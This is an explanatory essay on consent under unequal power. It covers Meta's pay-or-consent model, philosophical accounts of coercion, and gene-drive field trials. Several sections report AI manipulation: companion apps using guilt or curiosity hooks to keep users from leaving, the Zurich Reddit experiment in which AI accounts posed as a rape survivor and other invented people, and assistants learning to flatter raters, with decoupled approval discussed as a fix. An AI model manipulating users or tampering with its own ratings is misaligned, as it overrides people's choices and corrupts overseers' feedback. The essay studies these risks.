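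Stopping immediately can also leave her worse off. If one agent has cancelled her home insurance and another hasn't yet bought the new policy, stopping then leaves her uninsured. Like the surgeon who has to close the wound before stopping, the agents need to leave her safe. They could try to restore the old policy, but they should ask her before buying the new one.

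## Pay or consent: offers that are hard to refuse

People sometimes have a right to refuse consent but find it too expensive to use. In November 2023, Meta made Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union choose between letting it use their personal data to target ads, paying a monthly subscription for an ad-free version, and leaving. Regulators have disputed ever since whether users who agreed to the tracking did so freely.

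### How the dispute developed

Germany's competition authority had forbidden Facebook to combine people's data from its different services and from outside websites without their consent. Meta challenged this, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) held that a dominant company's users can still validly consent. But it called dominance "an important factor" in whether consent is free, and required the company to prove that users consented freely.

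The same judgment gave Meta grounds for charging users. Lewis Silkin (2023) explained that users had to be free to refuse consent "without being obliged to refrain entirely from using the service". The court added that a company could offer users who refused an equivalent version "if necessary for an appropriate fee", which IAPP described as an apparent endorsement of "pay or okay" models.

Meta's subscription cost about €10 or €13 a month, according to *EU*, a Dutch news report from Tweakers. Tech Policy Press' *Pay or Okay* lists the data that people had to let Meta use for advertising if they didn't pay, including their messages, purchases and the websites they opened inside the app.

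In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advised that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. It suggested that they also consider offering a free version whose advertisements use little or no personal data.

The European Commission was meanwhile investigating Meta under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms. Fortune (2024) reported its preliminary view that Meta didn't offer a less personalised but equivalent service, and didn't let users "freely consent" to the combining of their data. The Commission confirmed this view on 23 April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million, according to Taylor Wessing. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covers only the period from March 2024 until November 2024, when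 Meta introduced a free option with less personalised advertisements.

BEUC (2026) complains that this option appeared late in the series of screens, in wording that made it seem unimportant. Under further pressure, Meta agreed to change the choice again. The European Commission (2025) announced that from January 2026 users could either share all their data or share less and see ads that are less personalised. BEUC says the new screens still steer people towards full tracking, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas*.

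Meta appealed the fine in July 2025, and the case was still open a year later, according to Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026). Neither Meta nor the Commission has published how many people chose the free option with less tracking. Meta's advertising revenue grew by 18 per cent in Europe in the third quarter of 2026 and by 33 per cent in the United States and Canada, and one analyst blames the new option for part of the slowdown. If he is right, many people who agreed to tracking when refusing cost money may have refused once it was free. But advertising revenue depends on many other things, so the slowdown is weak evidence of what users wanted.

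### What each side can say

Meta can argue that it did what the court had described. It said that its subscription "follows the direction of the highest court in Europe". The legal scholar Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, also reads the judgment as letting dominant platforms charge people who reject data processing. Someone has to pay for a social network, and many European newspapers give their readers the same choice between tracking and a subscription. A person who dislikes both options can use another network or none at all.

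Meta also claims that advertising on its platforms generates €213 billion of economic activity in the EU and supports 1.4 million jobs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Meta introduce nuove opzioni per limitare i dati e gli annunci*. These are the company's own figures, but small businesses do use targeted ads to find customers. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, finds it striking that the Commission was willing to ignore the economic harm its enforcement causes.

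Meta's critics can reply that leaving Facebook is harder than cancelling a newspaper, because a reader can get the news elsewhere but a user can't take her relatives and customers with her if they all use Facebook. For years, Meta also promised on the site's homepage that it was "free and always will be", according to Tech Policy Press. Meta could also earn money from advertisements that used less personal data, as it has since done, so it never had to choose between full tracking and giving the service away.

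### Worse off than what?

The two sides disagree partly about what Meta's users were entitled to in the first place. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, meaning how things would otherwise go. Put simply, let b be the worth of the baseline to the person, a the worth of accepting the proposal and n the worth of refusing it:

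> threat: n < b
>
> offer: a > b and n ≥ b

Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day. One morning the owner says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Nozick suggests that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the person would prefer, so the owner is making a threat.

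Suppose that Facebook is worth €15 a month to a woman named Ana. Full tracking bothers her as much as losing €6 would, and advertisements based on little data bother her as much as losing €1. Agreeing to full tracking is then worth €9 to her, paying a €10 subscription is worth €5, and leaving is worth nothing. She agrees, because refusing would leave her with €5 at best. Whether Meta has threatened her depends on the baseline:

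| Baseline | Worth to Ana | Meta's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected: she has never had an account | €0 | Offer |
| Expected: her free account continues, tracking included | €9 | Threat |
| Required: an equivalent version at an appropriate fee, here €10 | €5 | Offer |
| Required: a free version that uses little data | €14 | Threat |

If Ana already has an account, Nozick's preference rule always makes Meta's proposal a threat, because she would prefer even her old account to paying. That seems too generous to her, since it would mean that any company threatens its customers when it starts charging for something it used to give away. What a company owes people is a better guide, but someone has to decide what that is, and the Commission and Meta disagree about it.

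### Coercion and taking advantage

Alan Wertheimer, another American philosopher, set out a two-part test in *Coercion* (1987). A proposal coerces someone, and so invalidates her agreement, only if she has no acceptable alternative and the proposal is wrongful. A surgeon who tells a patient that she will die unless he amputates her leg leaves her no acceptable alternative, but he does nothing wrong by telling her, so she can validly consent. A mugger's demand for someone's wallet at gunpoint meets both conditions.

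Joel Feinberg tested such theories with a case in *Harm to Self* (1986). A millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a woman's dying child, on condition that she has sex with him. If he has no duty to pay, refusing leaves her where she was, so on either of Nozick's baselines he has made an offer. Wertheimer's test doesn't count the proposal as coercion either. Feinberg calls it a coercive offer, because it gives her an option she didn't have before but leaves her practically no choice but to accept.

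Many people who deny that the millionaire coerces her would still say that he exploits her. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argues that someone can take unfair advantage of a person who consents and benefits. He discusses a 1903 English case in which the master of a tug found two ships in danger and demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed, and both sides gained, since losing the ships would have been worse. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. Wertheimer judges such bargains by comparing the price with what it would have been in a competitive market.

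These accounts classify Meta's original choice between paying and full tracking differently:

| Account | Meta's original choice |
|---|---|
| Nozick | An offer or a threat, depending on the baseline |
| Wertheimer on coercion | Not coercion for people who could comfortably pay or leave. Coercion for those who could do neither, if Meta owed them a free alternative |
| Feinberg | A coercive offer at most to people who would lose something vital, such as their livelihood |
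| Wertheimer on exploitation | Exploitation if Meta took more data or money than it could have with real competitors |

By July 2025 the subscription cost €7.99 a month, according to Observador's *Meta avisa utilizadores sobre uso de dados pessoais para personalizar publicidade* (2025). Meta could evidently charge less than it had at first, but we can't infer from this what a competitive price would be.

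If the consent was coerced, it is invalid, and the consent rule would forbid the tracking. But consent obtained through exploitation may be valid, so an AI system could follow the rule and still make unfair deals with everyone who needed its help. Preventing that takes a separate rule about fair terms. One difficulty with such a rule is that the tug's master might have had every right to sail past, and it is hard to explain why helping on harsh terms is worse than not helping at all.

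### Consent between unequal people

Another response is to deny that people can consent to anything proposed by someone much more powerful. Kukla and Greasley (2026), in *Quill Kukla*, discuss how some feminists applied this view to sex between men and women in a male-dominated society. Kukla, a philosopher at Georgetown University, rejects the view because it would leave no way to distinguish rape from other sex. The view would also mean that patients couldn't consent to medical treatment, since doctors have power over them. Treating a weaker person's consent as void also takes away choices that may matter a great deal to her.

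Kukla thinks that partial autonomy can be enough for consent. People need to be able to express what they want, understand each other and stop if they want to. Whether they can do so depends on their surroundings as well as their abilities. A woman at a party with no way home and nowhere else to stay can't easily leave, however clearly she thinks. Kukla uses the word "scaffolding" for the supports that make such choices possible, and would rather improve them than forbid the choice.

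In the transcript published by the University of Oxford, Kukla says that a small child can't consent to sex with an adult, and that a disabled person can't consent to sex with a caretaker they depend on completely. A wife who is afraid of her controlling husband and has no money of her own can't freely agree to a game that gives him still more control. Two people on roughly equal terms can freely agree to such a game if they first agree on a way to stop, such as a safe word.

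The Luxembourg judges similarly held in Meta's case that dominance makes free consent harder to prove but not impossible. The remedy is consistent with that view, since people may still agree to full tracking but can now refuse without having to pay or leave.

Keeping every option open can also hurt the weaker party. If landlords may ask for sex instead of rent, a tenant who would otherwise have got an ordinary lease may not get one. Kukla's argument therefore works better against rules that forbid weaker people from accepting certain offers than against rules that forbid stronger people from making them. The two kinds of rules are not always distinct, because punishing anyone who accepts a person's consent also takes a choice away from that person.

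### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Kukla's point about having a way to stop also applies to AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. Many of the companies behind them earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first had a language model play the user in six popular apps. After four exchanges, the model said it was leaving, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times in each app. In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. No replies in Flourish, a wellbeing app, used such pressure, so companies can make a companion that lets users leave without it.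 Some of the apps offer characters written by users, so part of the pressure may come from the role a character plays rather than the company's design.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 people in an online experiment. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

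| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Begs the person to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Protests that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the person by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

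The hint worked by making people curious. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the five manipulative messages. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8 per cent of the replies were polite, as if the chatbot might be offended.

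An extra minute and a half is a small loss. The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had never used before, so the experiment doesn't show how the same messages affect a lonely person who talks to a companion every night. The messages weren't coercive under Wertheimer's test, because participants could press "End Conversation" at any time. But a person who says goodbye is withdrawing from the conversation, and the manipulative replies are meant to make her reverse that decision without giving her a good reason.

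### When a provider changes its terms

Users' dependence on a service also gives its provider power over them when the provider changes it. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion app, and some users reacted with something like grief, as De Freitas and colleagues note. The following month the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. Users could not keep that version themselves because it ran on the company's computers.

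Regulators sometimes treat past terms as the baseline. Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp and later let them back for a fee. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages. The order lasts up to three years and is meant to prevent irreparable harm to competition while the Commission investigates. It protects businesses that relied on those terms, but doesn't establish that Meta must always provide them.

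Suppose a woman has talked to a companion app for two years, and the company proposes new terms:

| New terms | Compared with what she expects | Compared with what the company owes her |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €5 more for a new voice feature | Offer | Offer |
| Pay from next month for an app that was free, or leave with a copy of her conversations | Threat | Offer, if nobody promised to keep it free |
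| Pay €3 and the company will stop unlawfully selling her conversations, as it has always done | Offer | Threat |
| Pay again or lose a year's subscription she has already bought | Threat | Threat |

The company may owe her more if it encouraged her to depend on the app, for instance by having the companion beg her not to leave. It can't reasonably be required to run an expensive old model forever, but it could give her several months' notice, keep the old terms during that time, and provide a copy of her conversations in a format another app can use.

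An AI agent could put the same kind of pressure on its user. Suppose a household agent has filed a woman's taxes for years, and the day before the deadline it says it will stop unless she lets it read her private messages. Stopping would cross none of her boundaries, so the consent rule doesn't forbid the proposal, and she might well say yes. The rule also needs to forbid an agent from making its help conditional on a permission the help doesn't require. The agent could still insist on seeing her payslips, which it needs to file her taxes, but not her messages.

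## The Reddit persuasion experiment: agreement produced by the asker

A capable agent may not need to pressure people if it can persuade them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested how well AI systems persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, they award it a "delta". The participants didn't know that they were in an experiment or that a machine had written some of the replies.

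### Sixteen drafts of every reply

The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced each reply:

1. A program discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods.
2. In the generic method, language models saw only the post. In the personalised one, they also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a model trained on replies that had won deltas.
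3. The models drafted 16 replies, and another language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it appeared on the forum under an invented user name, typically after about 15 minutes.

Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time and generic ones 17 per cent, so guessing personal details about the posters seems to have made almost no difference. The third kind won one 9 per cent of the time, and replies from ordinary users about 3 per cent. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that nobody later deleted. If people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. The AI accounts also used false identities, so some of their success may have come from invented life stories rather than better arguments.

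The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They reported that the study's accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission. The moderators asked the university to apologise, advise against publication, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future.

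The commission formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, but it considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. The university told the outlet that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

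### Two problems with consent

The people who posted had not agreed to take part. They had invited arguments, but the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, so their invitation hardly covered the AI's arguments. The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. Labelling each reply would have done so, but people can agree to a study without knowing who will be talking to them. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), everyone gave informed consent, and nobody learned whether their partner was a person or a machine. The drawback is that volunteers know someone is studying them, which the Zurich researchers wanted to avoid.

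The moderators say they would have refused permission, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason for not asking. They have helped other researchers and told Retraction Watch that they are happy to do so, especially when researchers approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The researchers also gave their own AI false information about consent. According to 404 Media, the instructions to the model that guessed people's personal details included the claim that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". A system that follows the consent rule but accepts its operator's claims about consent without checking them would still have guessed those details.

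Asking for consent would not have solved the other problem. The researchers had a system that wrote 16 arguments and picked the one most likely to win someone over, and they could have used it to write the request.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average, which fits the Zurich results. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

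The June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
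|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

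The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. This matters for consent because someone who can't spot false claims can't tell whether she is adequately informed.

The participants were paid to chat by text with strangers, and when Hackenburg and colleagues asked for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also found that persuasion was much weaker when a chatbot argued against people's views on an economic policy only when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks it had moved them by the equivalent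 of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 21. Kalla concludes that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. The larger figure may be more relevant to consent, because a person considering a request is already paying attention to the asker.

None of these studies measured whether AI can get people to consent to something that would otherwise wrong them, such as surgery or a search of their messages. Two other studies come closer because they measured what people did. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22 to 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI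 systems ask people to sign real petitions, which raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. So they were consenting to an act by someone else, though a minor one that they could easily stop. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the AI mostly got people to act on views they already held.

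### When a yes stops being evidence

A yes can stop being evidence of what someone wants, even if the asker has the best intentions. In Ramana Kumar's example, a babysitter who can predict the child's answers still has to choose some setting, and so in effect chooses the answer. The same is true of any other sign a powerful party might use to check that it is respecting someone's wishes.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Call each way of asking a framing, which includes the wording, the timing and what the asker mentions first. Suppose a woman would say yes to half of all framings of an act she endorses, and to 5 per cent of framings of an act she doesn't. If the asker has one fixed framing, a yes is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times likelier for an act she endorses. But suppose the asker can simulate her response to n independent framings and use one that works. If p is the chance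 that a single framing works, the chance of finding at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes that, before asking, there was an even chance that she endorsed the act.

| Framings tested | Yes to an act she endorses | Yes to an act she doesn't | How many times likelier | Chance that she endorses it, after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 | 81% |
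| 16 | Nearly 100% | 56% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

With 60 framings, her yes is almost no evidence that she endorses the act. This is true even if the asker never lied to her or wanted to mislead her. A company that tries many wordings and keeps the one that gets the most agreement is running a cruder version of the same search.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that framings succeed or fail independently. Many people would refuse some things however anyone asked. Suppose half of those who don't endorse an act would never agree to it, and the other half would say yes to 10 per cent of framings. The average is still 5 per cent, but trying 60 framings would get a yes from only about half of them, so a yes is still about twice as likely for an endorsed act.

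It also assumes that the simulation is accurate. If the simulation were useless, the asker would in effect be picking a framing at random, and a yes would count in full. Current systems are closer to this case. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade someone most. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive on average. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which uses discussions from r/changemyview, finds that language models differ systematically from people in what changes their minds, and cautions against using their judgements as stand-ins for human responses. Kumar's problem therefore mainly concerns systems that predict people much better than current ones do.

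### Lies, deal-breakers and pressure without lies

A woman's yes might still be valid consent even if it is weak evidence of what she endorses, since she did say it. Whether it is valid depends on what the asker did to get it.

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Tom Dougherty takes a strict view of lies about deal-breakers, which are facts that would make someone refuse if she knew them. He argues that people consent only to what they are willing to have happen, and that an encounter with a deal-breaking feature is against the person's will. Someone who lies to her about such a feature therefore acts without her valid consent, even if most people would think the feature trivial.

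For example, a woman might let an assistant read her bank statements because it says no human will see them. If the company's staff read them, and she would have refused had she known, her consent is not valid. Her consent would still be valid if the assistant lied only about which city the company is based in and she didn't care.

Neil Manson and Hallie Liberto both criticised Dougherty's argument in 2017. One difficulty is that people have deal-breakers they never mention. Suppose a woman would never sleep with a landlord, and her date is a landlord who doesn't know that she minds. If her deal-breakers limit what she consents to, he acts without her consent even though nobody lied. Dougherty could say that the man is blameless, but it is odd to say that he had no permission at all. A critic can hold instead that her consent covers what she and her partner could both take it to cover, and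 that lying to get it is a separate wrong. In the Reddit case, Dougherty's argument implies that someone who had posted did not consent to the conversation if talking to a machine was a deal-breaker for her. The critic reaches the same conclusion from the forum's public ban on undisclosed AI, because everyone could know that the invitation didn't extend to bots.

Neither view deals well with an asker who tells the truth but picks the one framing in 20 that works. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of the ideals that govern them. An asker manipulates a woman by waiting until she is exhausted, or by making her feel guilty as some companion apps do, but not by trying 60 explanations to find the one she understands best, even though both involve searching through framings. This distinction seems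 right, but it depends on what the asker is trying to do, and Kumar's babysitter isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

Another test is whether she would still agree after learning how the asker chose the framing. This would catch many tricks, but a good enough simulator could search for framings that pass it. A commenter on Kumar's post makes this point about powerful people who dislike flattery. They still end up surrounded by flatterers, who have learned not to sound like flatterers. Suppose the test rejects 19 out of every 20 framings that would win agreement to an unendorsed act. The asker then needs about 1,200 framings instead of 60 for the same 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, which may be a small obstacle for a fast machine.

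### Taking the question out of the asker's hands

The simplest remedy is fixed, neutral wording that the asker can't change. In the calculation, this makes a yes once again 10 times as likely for an act the person endorses as for one they don't. Someone still has to choose the wording, and "nine in ten patients survive" may get a different answer from "one in ten patients dies". The asker may also control everything else about the situation in which the question is asked. If it can show the same text at any of 60 moments, it can search for the moment most likely to get a yes instead of the wording most likely to get one.

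Someone other than the asker could decide how and when to ask for consent. Hospitals can do this by having someone other than the researcher explain a trial to a patient. This works only if that person gains nothing from the patient's agreement and the asker neither chooses nor briefs them. They also need the power to stop the project, which Zurich's ethics committee lacked.

Giving people time to reconsider should help too, because persuasion fades. But it may fade too slowly for a night's sleep to be enough. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. Asking again later, in fixed wording, would be better than waiting for her to object. In the example with 60 framings, if her first answer had no influence on her second, she would say yes both times to about 50 per cent of acts she endorses and about 5 per cent of those she doesn't, which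 restores the factor of 10. The asker would have to leave her alone in between and delay the act until she had answered again.

Another approach changes how developers train the system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different acts and learns to repeat those that earn high ratings. If it can influence the person rating it, it may learn to do that instead of learning to do the task. Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy, decoupled approval, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The system draws two acts independently from its current policy π, which gives the probability of each act. It carries out one, a, and asks the person to rate the other, q. It learns only from the rating of q.

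Suppose an assistant can flatter its user before she rates it, and flattery adds 3 points to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training, flattery earns those 3 points and the assistant learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, the points go to q, which is just as likely to be any other act the assistant might have chosen. If c(a) is the amount that the act carried out adds to her rating, its average effect on learning is:

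> E[c(a) × ∇log π(q)] = E[c(a)] × E[∇log π(q)] = 0

Here ∇log π(q) is the change to the system that would make q more likely. Its average is zero because making some acts more likely makes others less likely. The flattery therefore adds noise but doesn't teach the assistant to flatter. The proof holds only if the influence is the same whichever act she rates. If the assistant also writes the description of q, it can make some acts sound better than others, and the influence no longer cancels out.

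Decoupled approval can remove a reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't provide consent. The user rates an action the assistant isn't taking, so the assistant still needs her permission for the action it does take.

Kumar doubts that any procedure is enough. He suggests that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, though he doesn't think anyone can remove that difference completely. He also wants people to be able to object and change their minds throughout, since they may later notice things they couldn't have foreseen. This approach avoids treating people as unable to judge for themselves, but it would require the more powerful party to give up abilities that may be why people want its help.

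It may be enough to limit those abilities while the system is asking for something. In the table, a yes is hardly more likely for an endorsed act than for an unendorsed one when the system has 60 framings, but about four times as likely when it has 5. The contest with the debaters also offers some evidence that limits can work. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters. But it was still as persuasive as they were, and few people who ask for consent are that skilled.

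## Gene-drive mosquitoes and the consent of everyone affected

A person's consent, however fairly obtained, waives only that person's own claims, and some acts affect thousands of people. Malaria kills about 14,000 people a year in Burkina Faso, according to Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*. The research consortium Target Malaria hopes to reduce the disease by genetically altering the mosquitoes that carry it. If it releases the altered mosquitoes, they will also reach people who refused consent.

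The consortium's long-term plan relies on a gene drive. An ordinary gene passes from one parent to about half of the offspring, while a gene drive passes to nearly all of them, as Roberts and Thizy (2022), in *Articulating ethical principles guiding Target Malaria's engagement strategy*, explain. The drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Suppose a share q of these chromosomes carries the drive, mosquitoes mate at random and the copying never fails. If the drive didn't harm its carriers, the share after n generations would be:

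> 1 − (1 − q)^(2ⁿ)

Starting from 1 per cent, the drive would reach 47 per cent after six generations and 92 per cent after eight. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that Target Malaria's researchers made caged populations collapse with a drive that damages a gene females need to produce eggs.

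Nobody could confine a release of gene-drive mosquitoes to people who had agreed to it. Winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, and Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* warns that the altered genes can't be recalled. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* points out that residents can't opt out of an area-wide release the way a patient can decline a trial drug.

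Neither of the two releases in Burkina Faso involved a gene drive. In July 2019, researchers released about 6,400 sterile males in the village of Bana to learn how long they lived and how far they flew. In August 2025, they released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan, altered so that nearly all their offspring would be male. Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*.

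### Four signatures for a village

Target Malaria asks for a household's consent before collecting mosquitoes in a bedroom, but asks the whole community to decide on a mosquito release. Target Malaria's *What is the difference between informed consent and informed community agreement?* (2023) describes individual consent as inadequate for community-level activities.

Bana had about 759 inhabitants, according to *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*. Pare Toe and colleagues, who worked on the project, describe how they sought the village's agreement:

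1. They held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how the village made decisions.
2. They drew up a list of people who could speak for it, checked the list with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and presented it to a village meeting.
3. They explained the release with pictures and a play, and worked out a shared vocabulary with the villagers.
4. After an ethics committee had approved the procedure, they asked for a decision. The chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed for everyone.

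The representatives agreed in 2018. Four months before the release, the researchers surveyed the village's households, usually interviewing the head of the household. Of 126 people, 76 could describe the release, which is 60 per cent, though the paper gives 56. Of 148 people, 143 agreed to it. This is good evidence of wide support, but people may have been reluctant to criticise the project to its own researchers. The villagers never asked whether individuals could refuse the release. Pare Toe and colleagues take this as a sign that the group's decision took priority in Bana, but some people may not have known they could ask.

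Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, argue that living near a release doesn't make someone a research subject, and that requiring everyone's consent would obstruct important research for no clear ethical reason. Researchers don't aim the mosquitoes at anyone, and most trials release males, which don't bite. A resident becomes a subject if researchers take her blood, survey her, or enter her home or land and record its location.

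That argument is convincing for a few thousand sterile males, which intrude on villagers hardly more than a neighbour's bees do. It is less convincing for gene-drive mosquitoes, whose later generations would include biting females and might remove a species from the region. The residents might still not be research subjects, but people can have a say over things that research rules don't cover.

### A yes from the villages and a no from the state

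The journalist Zahra Moloo visited the area without the project's help before the first release. Moloo (2018) reports that people on the outskirts knew much less about the project than leaders in the centre, and that Target Malaria was their only source of information. Officials in nearby Nasso still had questions. The consortium had said it was "not logistically possible" to get consent from every person affected. Moloo replied that consent is both hard to get and important because the technology could affect so many people. Her interviews weren't a systematic survey, but they included people outside Bana, whom the later household survey left out. ETC Group's *A Question of Consent* (2019) also objected to the release, and reported that hundreds of organisations wanted a moratorium on gene drives outside the laboratory.

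According to Target Malaria, two national agencies, an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites approved the 2025 release. A week after the release, the authorities told the researchers to stop, and police raided their institute. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project. That ministry supervises the biosafety agency that had authorised the release six weeks earlier. UA.News reports that the government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty.

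The villagers could waive their own claims, but not other people's or the state's. The government also changed its mind in time to limit the effects of the release. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that the government sent a team to kill the released mosquitoes with insecticide. If the mosquitoes had carried a gene drive, spraying one village a week or two later might not have been enough.

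### Blood that told a story about a whole tribe

In Bana, the community's agreement was used in place of individual consent. The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, had the opposite problem, because individual members had signed consent forms for research that affected the whole tribe.

Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the tribe, many of whom had diabetes and hoped to learn why. The consent form mentioned research on "behavioral/medical disorders", but many donors believed the study was about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university.

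The form might have covered research on schizophrenia, but it hardly covered research on migration. The Havasupai believe their people began in the canyon, but the research suggested their ancestors had come from Asia. Findings about inbreeding and mental illness could also stigmatise relatives who had never given blood. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to return the samples and pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members.

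Better individual consent forms would have solved only part of this problem. Even if every donor had knowingly agreed to the migration study, the other members would still have had to live with its conclusions. But giving the tribe a say would let its council stop a member from contributing her own blood to research she believes in. It seems fair to require the tribe's agreement for a study that presents its findings as facts about the tribe, and only the member's agreement for a study that doesn't identify the tribe.

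### Whether indigenous peoples can refuse

International law already recognises a form of group consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires states to seek "free, prior and informed consent" for certain acts. The Indigenous people concerned must decide without pressure, before the act begins, and with the information they need.

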